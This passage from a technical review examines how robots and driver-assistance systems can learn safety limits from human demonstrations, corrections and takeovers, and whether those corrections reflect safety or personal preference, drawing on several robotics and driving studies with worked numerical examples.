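Real drivers don't visit every safe state, but Qadri and colleagues point out that many tasks together can provide similar coverage. They tested this with two simulated cars steering around a circular obstacle. One car had about twice as much control over its speed and turning as the other. The demonstrations covered about 200 combinations of start and goal, and came from trained policies that had been given the obstacle's location. The constraints the algorithm learned resembled the tubes that a numerical solver calculated for the two cars,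 and the less agile car had the larger tube. The researchers attributed the remaining errors to parts of the space that the demonstrations hardly covered.

They also explain why people had mistaken such constraints for failure sets. Earlier studies often used robots that could stop or turn almost instantly, and for such robots the tube and the failure set are nearly the same.

### Moving a limit to another machine

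A learned tube depends on the brakes and steering of the machine that produced the data, which becomes a problem when a company buys new robots. If engineers take a limit learned on a robot with weak brakes and use it on one with strong brakes, the new robot will keep 2 metres from the wall at 2 metres per second, although 1 metre would be enough. That is safe, but in a crowded building the robot may find no permitted path.

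Transferring a limit from a robot with strong brakes to one with weak brakes needs more care. The limit learned with strong brakes allows a speed of 2 metres per second at any distance over 1 metre from the wall. If the robot with weak brakes plans far enough ahead, using a correct model of its own brakes, it will start slowing down at 2 metres to avoid violating the limit later. But if engineers use the limit as an alarm that triggers the brakes, braking starts at 1 metre and the robot hits the wall at about 1.4 metres per second.

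Qadri and colleagues agree that a limit learned on a perfectly agile machine does not make a less agile one too cautious, but they argue that a limit learned on a moderately agile machine would. This doesn't seem to follow from their definitions. They assume that the less agile machine's tube contains the more agile machine's tube. Any policy that keeps the less agile machine out of its own tube therefore also obeys the limit learned on the more agile machine, so that limit rules out no safe policy.

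Qadri and colleagues suggest recovering the wall itself by learning constraints on several machines and keeping only the states forbidden for all of them. With the two robots in the braking example, this would leave the tube of the robot with better brakes, which still extends a metre from the wall at 2 metres per second. Slow approaches would be more informative. At 0.2 metres per second, even the robot with weaker brakes needs only 2 centimetres to stop, so the edge of its tube is almost at the wall.

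Designers can also restrict what the constraint may depend on. In *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*, Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026) separately learn how the machine moves and what it must avoid. In some tests, they specified in advance that the limit was a single position that a simulated robot must not pass. A limit of this form can't include a braking distance that changes with speed. For one running robot with a true limit at −3, the algorithm estimated −2.98 from a single demonstration, but for another robot with the same limit it estimated −2.05.

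### From demonstrations to corrections

Zhang and colleagues also have a version for constraints of unknown shape. It makes small random changes to the expert's actions and predicts the resulting motion. If that motion would have earned more reward, the algorithm treats it as forbidden, because an optimal expert would otherwise have chosen it. In four simulated mazes, the overlap between the learned and the true forbidden areas averaged 0.71, where 1 is a perfect match. The strongest method they compared it with reached 0.43.

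This reasoning turns anything the expert cares about into a constraint, unless the designers have included it in the reward. Suppose the reward for a delivery robot depends only on speed, and the person demonstrating keeps to the side of the corridor out of courtesy. Driving down the middle would have earned more reward, so the algorithm will forbid it. *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (2026) makes a similar objection to constraint learning in general, that designers have to separate the task from safety beforehand, while people's preferences mix several objectives.

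*Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (Yang and Sibai, 2025) compares the expert with a reference controller that ignores safety. Yang and Sibai acknowledge that if the expert departs from this controller for reasons other than safety, the learned constraint becomes too cautious. Equipment can have the same effect. *When a Robot is More Capable than a Human* (Li, Jain and colleagues, 2025) notes that joysticks and hardware restrictions often keep experts from demonstrating the best behaviour. If no expert visited a place, it may have been awkward to reach rather than unsafe.

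The theorem concerns demonstrations. To infer the tube from corrections, an engineer also needs an assumption about how the expert decides when to act. In a demonstration, the expert controls the robot, and the informative states are the ones she never enters. When she supervises, the robot may go where she would never have taken it, and her silence there may mean that she hasn't noticed the danger. When she does step in, the robot's position depends on her judgement and reaction delay as well as its ability to brake.

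If the rule for intervening is known exactly, one intervention can be enough to reveal a safety limit. *Inverse Safety Filtering* (Nguyen, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies teams of robots, such as two carrying furniture together. Each robot has a safety filter, a program that changes a planned action as little as possible to keep the robot safe. For a round obstacle, let h be the squared distance from the robot to the obstacle's centre minus the obstacle's squared radius. The filter allows h to shrink by no more than a fixed fraction at each step.

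A second robot that knows both the planned and the filtered action can infer the obstacle's direction, because the filter pushes the first robot away from it. The fixed fraction then gives the distance. If the obstacle's radius is 1 metre, the fraction is 62.5 percent, and the filter still lets the first robot move 1 metre straight towards the obstacle, then that robot must have moved from 3 metres to 2 metres from the obstacle's centre. This move reduces h from 8 to 3, exactly 62.5 percent, and no other starting distance fits. The second robot therefore knows where the obstacle is, which gives it the failure set.

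This calculation needs the robot's original plan, the obstacle's radius and the filter's exact rule. No such rule is available for human supervisors, so researchers have to estimate one from the supervisors' corrections.

### The supervisor's own safe set

*Modeling Supervisor Safe Sets for Improving Collaboration in Human-Robot Teams* (McPherson, Scobee and colleagues, 2018) assumes that people intervene rather like a safety filter, but with an inaccurate idea of what the robot can do. The idealized supervisor has a belief about how the robot moves, which implies a safety value V for every state. She steps in when V falls to a margin μ. In the noisy version, she steps in at μ + w, where w comes from a normal distribution with variance σ² and takes a new value each time she judges. The noise represents errors in observation and variation in reaction time.

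To fit the model, the researchers prepare a library of possible beliefs and calculate V under each one. For each belief, they take the values of V at every point where the person intervened, and use their average as μ and their variance as σ². The most likely belief is the one under which these values vary least.

The wall shows how this works. In the invented data below, an operator stops a robot three times at different speeds.

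| Speed | Distance when she stops it | V if she believes in brakes of 2 m/s² | V if she believes in brakes of 1 m/s² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 m/s | 0.9 m | 0.65 m | 0.4 m |
| 2 m/s | 2.6 m | 1.6 m | 0.6 m |
| 3 m/s | 5.0 m | 2.75 m | 0.5 m |

If she thinks the robot has the weaker brakes, she always stops it with about half a metre to spare, but if she thinks it has the stronger ones, her margin varies from 0.65 to 2.75 metres for no apparent reason. The best fit is therefore the weaker brakes and a margin of 0.5 metres. The calculation doesn't use the robot's real braking strength and estimates only what the operator believes.

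McPherson and colleagues tested the model on people who supervised simulated robots that moved at a constant speed and could only steer. Participants first drove a robot for a minute to get a feel for it, then watched robots heading for an obstacle and decided when to intervene. This produced 440 intervention points. In 397 of them, or 90 percent, the robot could still have turned away in time, and in the other 43 it was too late. Most interventions therefore came before the robot reached the true tube, and a learner that treated them as marking the tube's edge would have made the tube too large.

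In the last part of the study, participants supervised teams of robots crossing a screen with ten obstacles on it. A robot detected an obstacle in 80 percent of its encounters, and the participant had to remove any obstacle a robot missed. Participants lost half as many points for a removal as for a crash. When a robot did detect an obstacle, it turned away at the edge of one of three safe sets. The standard set used the robot's true steering and the obstacle's true size. The learned set came from the participant's own interventions, and the conservative set used the true steering but doubled the size of the obstacle.

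A false alarm occurred when a person removed an obstacle that all the nearby robots had detected. The researchers predicted how often false alarms would occur by counting how many of the 440 intervention points lay inside each safe set, where a robot would not yet have turned.

| Safe set | Average false alarms per trial | Predicted, relative to standard | Observed, relative to standard |
|---|---|---|---|
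| Standard | 12.54 | 100% | 100% |
| Learned | 7.31 | 55% | 58% |
| Conservative | 4.68 | 29% | 37% |

The learned and conservative sets both led to significantly fewer false alarms than the standard set, with no significant difference between the two. People did not trust the robots with learned sets significantly more than those with standard sets. They also did not significantly prefer the learned sets to the conservative ones, although most of the learned sets allowed shorter detours. McPherson and colleagues think participants cared more about being able to tell what the robots were doing than about short paths.

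The predictions are close enough to suggest that the model captures where people intervene, but they would have been just as close if people had intervened there for reasons unrelated to safety. For example, a supervisor has less reason to step in when the robot turns earlier, whether she was worried about a crash or disliked sharp turns.

### Caution or taste

Some participants probably did dislike sharp turns. Of the eleven fitted sets, three resembled the standard set and three the conservative one. The other five had a different shape, which McPherson and colleagues say reflects a "preference for gradual, pre-emptive arcs". The model has no term for such a preference, so if someone steps in early because she likes gentle turns, the fit can only represent this as a belief that the robot steers poorly or a desire for a large margin. For these five people, the estimated safe set may partly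 reflect their idea of good driving.

Deducting points for long detours would help separate the two, just as a bonus for punctuality would in the corridor. The study didn't test this, though the researchers suggest making efficiency more central to the task in future work. In the meantime, an engineer could use the fitted set to guide a robot's normal driving and enforce only the true tube as a constraint.

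The researchers also left out anyone whose fitted set was less cautious than the standard one, because their model assumes that supervisors don't overestimate a robot's agility. They recruited 12 people and report the fitted sets of 11. The exclusion is sensible if the sets are going to steer robots, because a less cautious set could make a robot reckless. But it means the study can't show how common overconfident supervisors are, and their corrections are the ones most likely to come too late.

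McPherson and colleagues also describe a way to keep such people in the data, which is to restrict the fitting procedure to beliefs at least as cautious as the truth. Corrections can then widen the margin around the true tube but cannot make the robot enter it.

This safeguard works only if the engineers and the supervisors agree on what counts as a failure. In their household study, Hedlund-Botti and colleagues found that the two groups sometimes disagree. The researchers had designed some trials to fail, for example by having the robot collide with something, and expected people to score these between 1 and 3 out of 10. When the robot was putting away a bottle of bleach, the failed trials averaged 5.6, because not everyone minded the collisions. The researchers decided to tell future participants that the robot should finish its tasks without colliding. Without such an instruction, two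 people's corrections may refer to different failure sets.

### Learning a limit from the direction of a correction

Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Safe MPC Alignment with Human Directional Feedback*, learn a constraint while the person is correcting the robot. MPC stands for model predictive control, in which a robot plans a short way ahead, carries out the first action and then plans again. The robot knows the cost J of a plan in terms of its task. It doesn't know the safety constraint g ≤ 0, where g is a sum of features with unknown weights. It chooses the plan with the lowest value of

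B = J − γ ln(−g).

Safe plans have a negative g. As a plan approaches the boundary, g approaches zero and the second term grows without bound, so no finite reduction in J can offset crossing it. The number γ sets how strongly the robot keeps away from the boundary. The weighted sum that Bajcsy and colleagues used for the coffee-carrying arm could not express such a limit.

A correction is a direction, such as "left" or "up", and its strength doesn't matter. Xie and colleagues assume that, on average, corrections point in a direction that lowers B when B is calculated with the constraint the person has in mind. They also assume that people correct the robot before it leaves the region they consider safe. Each correction then eliminates all weights inconsistent with either assumption.

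When only one number is unknown, the method resembles a guessing game. Suppose a robot gains one unit for every metre it advances and must not pass an unknown point L. It knows only that L lies between 2 and 6 metres, so it first guesses the midpoint, 4. With γ at 0.5, B is lowest half a metre before the supposed limit, so the robot stops at 3.5 metres. If the person pushes it back, L must be less than 4, because with any higher L the push would have made B worse. L must also be more than 3.5, because the robot was in her safe region at 3.5 metres. The robot's next guess for L is 3.75. If she had pushed it forwards instead, the algorithm would have concluded that L was above 4.

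With more weights, the remaining possibilities form a many-sided region, and each correction slices it with two flat cuts. The robot takes its next guess from the centre of the largest ellipsoid that fits inside, so that every cut removes a substantial part. If there are r weights, where r is at least 2, a correction leaves no more than 1 − 1/r of the volume. The number of corrections needed to find acceptable weights is therefore at most

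K = ln( volume of acceptable weights / starting volume ) / ln( 1 − 1/r ), rounded up.

This guarantee holds if the acceptable weights lie in the starting region and the corrections satisfy the assumptions. A test with a simulated pendulum had two weights to learn. The starting region was a square with sides of 8, and any weights within 0.02 of the true ones were acceptable. The formula gives 16 corrections. (The paper gives 17.28, apparently because it leaves π out of the area of the circle.) In 50 runs with simulated corrections, the method needed about 12 on average. A comparison method that also used the strength of the corrections needed about 240.

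Xie and colleagues also prove that if the starting region contains no acceptable weights, the remaining region shrinks towards the edge of the starting region. The algorithm therefore reports a misspecification if its final guess is very close to that edge. When the researchers gave the pendulum a starting square that was too small, the algorithm stopped at the edge after seven corrections.

The test can detect a limit outside the range that the designers allowed for, but it doesn't check whether the corrections were about safety. A person who pushes the robot back at 3.5 metres out of courtesy produces the same cut as one who fears a collision. If she is consistent, the algorithm will settle on the distance she considers polite, which is well inside the starting region, and report success.

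A late correction causes a more dangerous error. If the true limit were 3.2 metres and the person didn't push the robot back until 3.5, the algorithm would conclude that 3.5 was still safe and rule out the true limit for good. People can use an emergency stop when the robot has gone too far, but the algorithm only restarts the robot from a safe place and doesn't learn from the stop, although a stop is often the clearest sign that someone saw danger.

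Fifteen people tested the method on three tasks. In two computer games they used a keyboard to correct a drone flying through a gate and a robot arm reaching through a slot. In the third task they pushed a real arm that had to pour water into a sink while moving past it. A trial failed if it took too many corrections or the person gave up, and a pouring trial also failed if 50 grams or less ended up in the sink.

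| Task | Success rate | Average corrections in successful trials |
|---|---|---|
| Drone through a gate | 89.3% | 15.7 |
| Simulated arm through a slot | 89.3% | 16.5 |
| Real arm pouring water | 84.0% | 6.9 |

Xie and colleagues attribute the failures mainly to wrong corrections. In one trial, a person mistakenly sent the drone up at the start and never managed to fix the mistake. The algorithm never restores weights it has eliminated, so an early mistake can make the correct answer unreachable. The researchers propose allowing some slack in each cut, or filtering out suspicious corrections first.

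Even in successful trials, the drone learned only part of the limit. Its targets were all higher than the gate, so it kept climbing and people mostly corrected it near the top edge. When the researchers averaged the learned constraints, the boundary matched the gate only near that edge. They expect the drone would fail if given a target below the gate. Corrections provide information about a boundary where the robot comes close to it, and this drone rarely came close to the bottom edge.

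In the pouring task, the arm probably learned some things that were not safety limits. Xie and colleagues describe a trial in which the arm spilled water after two corrections but poured into the sink after three. The person was still not satisfied with how it poured and made two more corrections. The algorithm used these to adjust the safety constraint, just as it had used the first three, even though the water was already going into the sink.

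## Preferences and comfort in takeovers from assisted driving

In assisted driving, people mostly correct the car for reasons other than safety, so a learner that treats every correction as a safety limit would often be wrong. The clearest evidence is the commuting study by Schwager and colleagues, because its drivers explained each takeover themselves.

### What the Porsche commuters wanted

Twenty-six Porsche employees took part, but the researchers discarded nine people's data because of problems such as poor voice notes and faulty loggers. The other 17 made 165 commutes, covering 4,334 kilometres in 92.8 hours. The researchers told them to use the speed-control function as much as possible and to take over whenever they felt the need. Each voice note was supposed to cover what the driver had done, the situation, the reason, and what the car should have done instead. If a note was missing,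 the researchers supplied the reason only where the vehicle data made it obvious.

The result was 3,335 labelled takeovers, or one every 1.7 minutes. This count includes changes to the set speed, which drivers made with a lever rather than a pedal. The researchers also calculated the percentages for each driver and averaged them, so that people with long commutes would not dominate the results.

| Reason | Share of takeovers, drivers weighted equally |
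|---|---|
| Personal preference | 53.7% |
| Traffic the function was not built for | 27.7% |
| Wrong map or sensor data | 12.3% |
| Unintentional | 2.3% |
| Unknown | 2.3% |
| Other | 1.4% |

Across the sub-categories combined, about four in five preference takeovers made the car go faster, or slow down later, than it would have by itself. Adjustments on straight roads made up 25.6 percent of all takeovers, and in most of these the driver set the speed slightly above the legal limit. Another 14.4 percent concerned curves, turns and roundabouts, where drivers most often wanted to take a roundabout faster. About 10 percent concerned speed limit signs. The function speeds up only after passing a sign and finishes slowing down before it reaches a lower limit, and some drivers wanted to speed up sooner or slow down later.

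Six drivers made over 80 percent of the late slowdowns for lower limits, and five made more than half of the early accelerations. Only three used the lever to set a speed below the legal limit. If Porsche changed the function to suit the six who brake late, most of the others would probably like it less. However, the drivers had different commutes, and someone whose route has no sharp bends can't correct the car in one.

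At the end of the week, 13 of the study's 17 drivers agreed that they had been satisfied with the function in the situations where they hadn't intervened. Three were neutral and one disagreed. For most of these drivers, then, it would have been fair to treat a lack of intervention as acceptance, as Spencer and colleagues' method does.

Drivers who more often corrected the function in situations it was designed to handle were less satisfied with it overall (rank correlation −0.53). For takeovers outside those situations, the correlation was weaker (−0.32) and not statistically significant. Schwager and colleagues suggest that drivers may forgive a system for not doing what it wasn't built to do. The study had only 17 drivers, so this explanation is tentative, but it fits the idea that braking for a red light is part of the driver's job rather than a sign of dissatisfaction with the car.

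### How many takeovers concerned safety

Schwager and colleagues did not sort the takeovers by danger, but their sub-categories allow a rough estimate of how many involved danger. The estimate in the table below includes takeovers in which the car might have hit something, or entered a junction without permission, if the driver had done nothing. It was calculated from the published percentages and is not a finding of the study.

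| Takeover | Calculation | Share of all takeovers |
|---|---|---|
| Braking where the driver must give way | 47.2% of 27.7% | 13.1% |
| Braking at a red light | 24.7% of 27.7% | 6.8% |
| The sensors missed a vehicle ahead | 46.6% of 7.0% | 3.3% |
| The sensors lost a vehicle too early | 7.2% of 7.0% | 0.5% |
| Total | | 23.7% |

Applying the same splits to the raw counts gives 21 percent. A generous estimate would add overtaking, merging, reactions to cars cutting in and similar manoeuvres (4.7 percent), and every preference for a lower speed (8.7 percent), since someone who slows for a bend may be afraid of skidding. That brings the total to 37 percent.

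Most of the 23.7 percent are red lights and give-way points, which the function was not designed to handle. Engineers improving the function within its existing design would look at the other takeovers, which were caused by preferences or wrong data. Missed and lost vehicles make up only about 6 percent of these, and adding all the preferences for lower speeds brings the share to 19 percent. A learner that treated every takeover within the design as a warning would therefore be wrong at least four times out of five.

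Even a takeover that prevents harm can partly reflect a preference. A driver who takes over and brakes gently 100 metres before a red light has to stop at the line, but where she starts braking mostly reflects how she likes to slow down.

These shares would probably differ for other systems and drivers. The function doesn't steer, so nobody had to take over because the car was drifting out of its lane. The drivers were employees of the manufacturer who already knew the function and their route. In earlier tests, the researchers had found that people drove more cautiously when the function or the route was new to them, and needed to get used to the function before correcting it to suit their taste. New customers might therefore make fewer takeovers out of preference. The drivers also reported their own reasons, and a nervous driver may say that she simply prefers to go slower.

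The later simulator study by Schwager and colleagues tested whether a car could learn these preferences. When a driver used a pedal, the function averaged the driver's speed profile with its own, after some smoothing and the correction for late reactions, and followed the new profile on the next lap. The share of driving time in which drivers were correcting the car fell from 54.7 to 23.0 percent. Satisfaction with the car's speeds rose from 3.06 to 4.14 out of 5. Part of the improvement may have come from practice, because everyone drove the ordinary version first. The learning version also remembered set speeds, which drivers of the ordinary version had to enter again on every lap.

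Averaging is a sensible compromise between two preferences, but it would be dangerous if the driver's correction marked a safety limit. If the function drives at 50 km/h past a blind exit and the driver brakes to 30 because children run out of it, the function would aim for about 40 on the next lap. The researchers could treat all corrections as preferences because their simulated route contained only situations the function was designed for.

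### Fear, embarrassment and fun

Tesla's systems also steer, and one of them, Full Self-Driving (FSD) Beta, drives on city streets. For *Why do drivers and automation disengage the automation?*, Nordhoff and De Winter (2023) interviewed 103 users of this system and the simpler Autopilot. They recruited people through online communities, and 91 percent of the respondents were men. The interviewees described when they usually switch the systems off or leave them off, rather than explaining each takeover as it happened. The study lists reasons that came up at least five times, which shows how many different reasons there are, but it doesn't estimate what share of takeovers each one caused.

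Many people took over because they expected the system to fail. One described waiting to turn left through a gap in oncoming traffic and wondering whether the car would accelerate hard enough. "Sometimes I'm just not willing to find out," he said, so he pressed the accelerator himself. Nordhoff and De Winter note that some of these takeovers may have been unnecessary, since nobody knows what the car would have done. The takeovers are evidence of the driver's perceived safe set and of how far the driver trusts the car to stay inside it.

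Others took over to avoid embarrassment. One driver saw a woman and her dog on a corner and switched FSD Beta off before the turn. The driver thought the car probably wouldn't hit them, but might turn so badly that the woman would think she was a terrible driver. In the log, this would look like a driver protecting a pedestrian. Interviewees also took over because a passenger was uncomfortable with the car's behaviour, or to avoid confusing or angering other road users.

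Some drivers took over just because they wanted to drive. One respondent said he switched Autopilot off when he was first in line at a traffic light so that he could accelerate harder than the car would, then switched it back on once he was up to speed. Another took over in corners that he thought the car could probably manage safely, because "it doesn't drive like me".

An engineer therefore can't classify a takeover as safety-related just because a pedestrian, junction or sharp bend was nearby. To help explain that driver's takeover, an engineer could put the woman at the corner behind a railing, like the resident behind the partition, which would remove the danger but keep the audience. Taking her away altogether wouldn't help, because it would remove both.

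Studies of other systems also suggest that danger explains only some takeovers. *Effects of Cognitive Distraction and Driving Environment Complexity* (Halin, Van Droogenbroeck and Devue, 2025) cites an analysis of real-world driving by Gershon and colleagues, which found that drivers often switched between levels of automation because the system didn't match their expectations or preferences, and not necessarily to reduce an immediate risk. In the 2025 paper's own simulator experiment, 29 people used cruise control for less of the time when traffic was heavier or there were roadworks. That could be caution, but they may also have found it tedious to keep adjusting the speed.

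### People employed to prevent accidents

Companies that test automated vehicles employ safety operators, who watch the vehicle and take over if necessary. These operators' takeovers, usually called disengagements, should reflect personal preference less often, because the operator's job is to prevent harm.

Official records can't easily confirm this. *Impact of Level 2/3 Automated Driving Technology on Road Work Zone Safety* (2025) defines a disengagement as a case in which a person must intervene because of a technical malfunction or for safety reasons. It notes that California requires companies in its testing programme to report disengagements. Under this definition, if an operator takes over because the ride is jerky but harmless, the company must either leave the event out or misreport it as a malfunction or safety intervention. *Learning from Disengagements* (2025) observes that earlier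 studies often focused on the frequency of disengagements, the conditions that contributed to them and the technical failures behind them, which leaves out what the operator wanted.

*Identification and Classification of Human Performance related Challenges during Remote Driving* (2025) describes an unusual case in which the safety driver corrected another person. In Las Vegas, remote drivers controlled cars over a data link, and a safety driver could override them with the pedals or steering wheel. The researchers analysed 183 overrides in 14,291.65 kilometres, or one every 78 kilometres, whereas the Porsche commuters intervened once every 1.3 kilometres.

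These rates aren't directly comparable. The Las Vegas researchers kept only the overrides in which the remote driver had made a mistake and the safety driver was right to step in. They excluded technical failures and mistakes by other road users, and would also have excluded a takeover made because the safety driver disliked how the remote driver braked. The 183 cases are good examples for teaching a machine what a justified override looks like, but they can't show how often professionals step in without good reason.

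### A band of acceptable risk

If drivers don't explain their takeovers, researchers have to infer the cause from the traffic. *Driver Behaviour during Control Transitions between Adaptive Cruise Control and Manual Driving* (Varotto, 2018) does this for adaptive cruise control, which holds a set speed but slows down to keep its distance from the vehicle ahead. Varotto's model uses Fuller's theory of risk allostasis, which proposes that drivers try to keep their feeling of risk and difficulty within an acceptable range. They fear losing control when the feeling rises above that range and get frustrated with their slow progress when it falls below.

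Varotto's data came from 23 BMW employees who each drove a test car on a motorway near Munich at rush hour. She divided the drives into one-second steps and used the 23,568 in which cruise control was on and the radar detected a vehicle ahead. She left out actions within ten seconds of a lane change. Drivers did not intervene in 97.9 percent of the remaining steps. They raised the set speed 210 times, pressed the gas pedal 106 times, lowered the set speed 125 times and switched cruise control off 55 times. So 64 percent of their actions were attempts to go faster.

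The model first compares the driver's felt risk with the two edges of the band. With closing speed meaning how much faster the car is than the one ahead, its estimate of felt risk is

1.76 + 0.0426 × speed / gap + 0.0381 × closing speed + 0.249 × extra acceleration + 0.528 × cut-ins + noise.

Speeds are in km/h and the gap is in metres. Extra acceleration is the car's acceleration minus that of the car ahead, in m/s². Cut-ins are the vehicles that moved into the gap during the next three seconds. Varotto uses them as a stand-in for the cut-ins the driver expected. The noise is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. Felt risk has no natural unit, so only its position relative to the band matters.

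The edges depend on the driver and on t, the number of seconds since cruise control came on. For an average driver they are

lower edge = t^(−0.125)

upper edge = lower edge + 2.86 × t^0.065.

In a typical situation for these actions, the car was travelling at 87 km/h, 45 metres behind a vehicle moving at almost the same speed, and cruise control had been on for 94 seconds. Felt risk without the noise is 1.86, and the band runs from 0.57 to 4.40. The noise pushes felt risk above the upper edge in about 0.6 percent of such seconds. The other rows of the table, calculated from Varotto's estimates, change one thing at a time.

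| Situation | Chance per second that felt risk is too high |
|---|---|
| Typical | 0.6% |
| One vehicle is about to cut in | 2.2% |
| The car is 20 km/h faster than the one ahead | 3.6% |
| The gap is half as long | 0.7% |
| Cruise control came on only five seconds ago | 1.7% |

Closing speed matters much more than the gap. Its estimate is among the firmest in the model, while the estimate for speed divided by gap isn't statistically significant. The band is narrower just after activation, so drivers are quicker to correct the car in both directions. It is also narrower for people who describe themselves as patient and careful, though only the effect on the band's width is statistically significant.

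The second part of the model predicts what drivers do when felt risk is outside the band. If felt risk is too high, they either switch cruise control off or lower the set speed. Typically, 14 percent switch cruise control off, but this rises to 79 percent in the last 1.6 kilometres before their exit. If felt risk is too low, drivers can press the gas pedal, raise the set speed or do nothing, and the model predicts that about 90 percent do nothing. Varotto suggests that people find it hard to notice changes in risk when risk is low, or that they are distracted.

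To test the model, Varotto fitted it without one section of the motorway, or without some of the drivers, and then predicted the missing actions. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, it scored about 0.77 for new sections and 0.78 for new drivers. The traffic situation therefore helps predict what drivers will do. However, the sample was small and unrepresentative, and Varotto warns that the results depend on how this particular cruise control behaves.

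### A limit on risk or a taste for less of it

The upper edge of the band resembles a safety limit, since in the model drivers always act when felt risk exceeds it. But Varotto inferred felt risk from speeds, distances and similar data instead of measuring it directly, and the equations would fit just as well if the inferred quantity were discomfort. The model also treats every switching-off of cruise control as a response to too much felt risk, even when a driver does it only because her exit is coming up.

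At the lower edge, drivers clearly trade a little more risk for better progress. The upper edge would also be a preference if drivers moved it when they had more to gain. Fuller's theory implies that they do, because it allows the acceptable level of risk to depend on the goals of the journey and the driver's mood. Someone late for a flight might let the car get closer to a lorry than she would on a Sunday outing. Varotto's study didn't vary or measure time pressure, which she lists as a factor for future research. Her estimates show that the edge differs between people and shifts after activation, but the same pattern could appear if the limit were fixed and drivers' beliefs about where it lies differed and shifted.

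Calculating the real danger doesn't fully settle whether a takeover reflects safety or preference either. Suppose the car is doing 87 km/h, 45 metres behind a vehicle that is 20 km/h slower. The cruise control in Varotto's study could brake at up to 3 m/s². If the vehicle ahead keeps its speed, cruise control needs only about 5 metres to match it, and a driver who takes over at 45 metres seems to prefer larger gaps. But if the vehicle ahead makes an emergency stop at 8 m/s², the car needs about 98 metres to stop under cruise control, while the other vehicle needs only 22. Cruise control would therefore need a gap of 76 metres to avoid a collision. A driver who reacted instantly and braked at 8 m/s² would need only 15. Taking over at 45 metres is then a sensible precaution, because she can brake harder than cruise control.

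Whether a takeover protects a safety limit can depend on what the driver thinks the vehicle ahead might do. Her feeling of risk may also not match the actual chance of a crash well. *A new computational perceived risk model for automated vehicles* (2023) describes the relationship between the two as still ambiguous.

A sharp change in people's feelings at a particular distance from the vehicle ahead wouldn't show that they refuse to go any closer. Many people notice a cold room only below a certain temperature and would still sit in one for a small payment. Siebert, Oehl and Pfister studied ratings of risk, difficulty, effort and comfort at different time gaps to the vehicle ahead. They report that researchers disagree about whether such feelings change steadily with driving conditions or only beyond a threshold, and they cite an earlier experiment that found a threshold.

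Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, collected a much larger set of recordings, with 16,446 takeovers by 364 drivers in 99 car models. They kept 6,206 after removing turns, lane changes, stops at lights or signs, and unclear cases. For each takeover in which the car was catching up with another vehicle, they calculated the time to collision, which is how long the car would take to hit that vehicle if neither changed speed. The lowest time to collision had a median of 12.8 seconds in the five seconds before the takeover and 8.7 seconds in the five seconds after it, so most of these drivers were in no immediate danger of hitting the vehicle ahead.

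Wang and Zhou separately reviewed 749 takeovers selected for small safety margins, unusual motion or strong reactions. In 323 of them, the car was rapidly approaching a vehicle in its path. The lowest time to collision after each of these 323 takeovers had a median of 2.5 seconds. Such data therefore include emergencies, but an algorithm that weights all takeovers equally would learn mostly from the calmer ones.

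Wang and Zhou also tested whether drivers react to the danger alone or also to how the car handles it. They used a measure called looming, which is the closing speed divided by the gap. A car closing at 5 metres per second from 50 metres away has a looming value of 0.10 per second. They fitted a model to how people braked after taking over, and used it to calculate what the looming would have been if a person had been driving for the previous second. If the model gives 0.09 when the actual value is 0.10, the excess is 0.01. For each 0.01 of excess, the odds that the driver would take over in the next quarter of a second were about 20 percent higher, after accounting for looming itself, closing speed and the car's own speed.

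So when two cars are equally close to a collision, drivers are more likely to take over from the one that brakes less like a person. They may prefer a familiar driving style, or they may rightly fear that the car hasn't noticed the vehicle ahead. In 97 of the 323 rapid approaches, a vehicle visible on the video was missing from the recorded data, appeared in it late or didn't match it. Adding the excess to the statistical model improved its predictions only slightly, from 0.756 to 0.765 on the same kind of scale that Varotto used. Wang and Zhou also caution that they compared the car with the average response in their data and didn't measure what each driver expected the car to do.

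## Habits, expertise and expectations of the supervisor

Wang and Zhou couldn't observe what drivers expected of their cars, but researchers can shape expectations in a laboratory by giving people robots with different track records. They can also show the same robot to people with different amounts of experience. In both kinds of experiment, people correct similar machine behaviour differently, so corrections partly reflect the supervisor.

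### Higher standards for a better robot

Wang and colleagues varied how reliably their robot arm placed shapes. Each of the 60 participants supervised 64 trials. For half the participants, the arm would have succeeded in 75 percent of trials if left alone, and for the other half in only 25 percent. When the arm was going to fail, it headed either for a hole of the wrong colour or for a spot with no hole. Participants could push it elsewhere whenever they chose. They believed that the arm was learning from them and that each success would earn them money. In fact, the arm followed preset paths, and everyone received the maximum payment.

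The researchers also varied how the arm moved. Some participants saw it take the direct route. Others saw legible motion, which exaggerates the direction of travel so that an observer can quickly guess the goal, or misleading motion, which first heads towards other holes.

The researchers expected people to trust the competent robot and therefore to correct it later, miss more of its failures and interfere less with its successes. The published results contradict all three predictions.

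| Measure | Competent robot | Weak robot |
|---|---|---|
| Average time of first correction, legible motion | 13.6 s | 14.8 s |
| Average time of first correction, direct motion | 13.5 s | 14.3 s |
| Path still to travel at that point, legible motion | 16% | 4% |
| Path still to travel at that point, direct motion | 14% | 5% |
| Would-be successes that people corrected | 9.8% | 2.0% |
| Would-be failures that people missed | 2.8% | 11.3% |

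Wang and colleagues suggest that people hold a competent robot to a high standard and step in at the first hint that it may fall short, but wait to correct a weak robot until it is clearly about to fail. On this account, the threshold for intervening depends on the robot's history. An algorithm that assumes a fixed threshold would score the competent robot's small deviations and the weak robot's large ones as equally bad.

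The timing results have some weaknesses. The statistical tests treated every correction as independent, although each person made many, and the researchers acknowledge that this may make the results look more certain than they are. The averages also mix necessary and needless corrections. About a quarter of the corrections to the competent robot were needless, compared with fewer than one in a hundred of those to the weak robot. If people made the needless corrections early, that alone would make the competent robot's average earlier. The rate of needless corrections also varied so much between people (a standard deviation of 17 percentage points) that a few participants must have made a large share of them.

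The study also tested whether people who push harder correct the arm more precisely, as they would if they were trading effort for accuracy. The correlation was positive in all six conditions but never exceeded 0.18, and it was 0.01 for the weak robot with legible motion. The force of a push was therefore a poor guide to the correction's precision.

### Figures that do not fit together

An algorithm that treats silence as approval is wrong whenever the supervisor leaves a failure uncorrected. Wang and colleagues found that 7.1 percent of uncorrected trials were failures with the competent robot, compared with 4.1 percent with the weak one. They advise researchers to be more careful about treating silence as approval when the robot is highly competent.

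These figures don't agree with the rates in the table above. Suppose a robot would fail in a share f of its trials, and people miss a share m of those failures and needlessly correct a share u of the successes. The share of uncorrected trials that are failures is then

f × m / [ f × m + (1 − f) × (1 − u) ].

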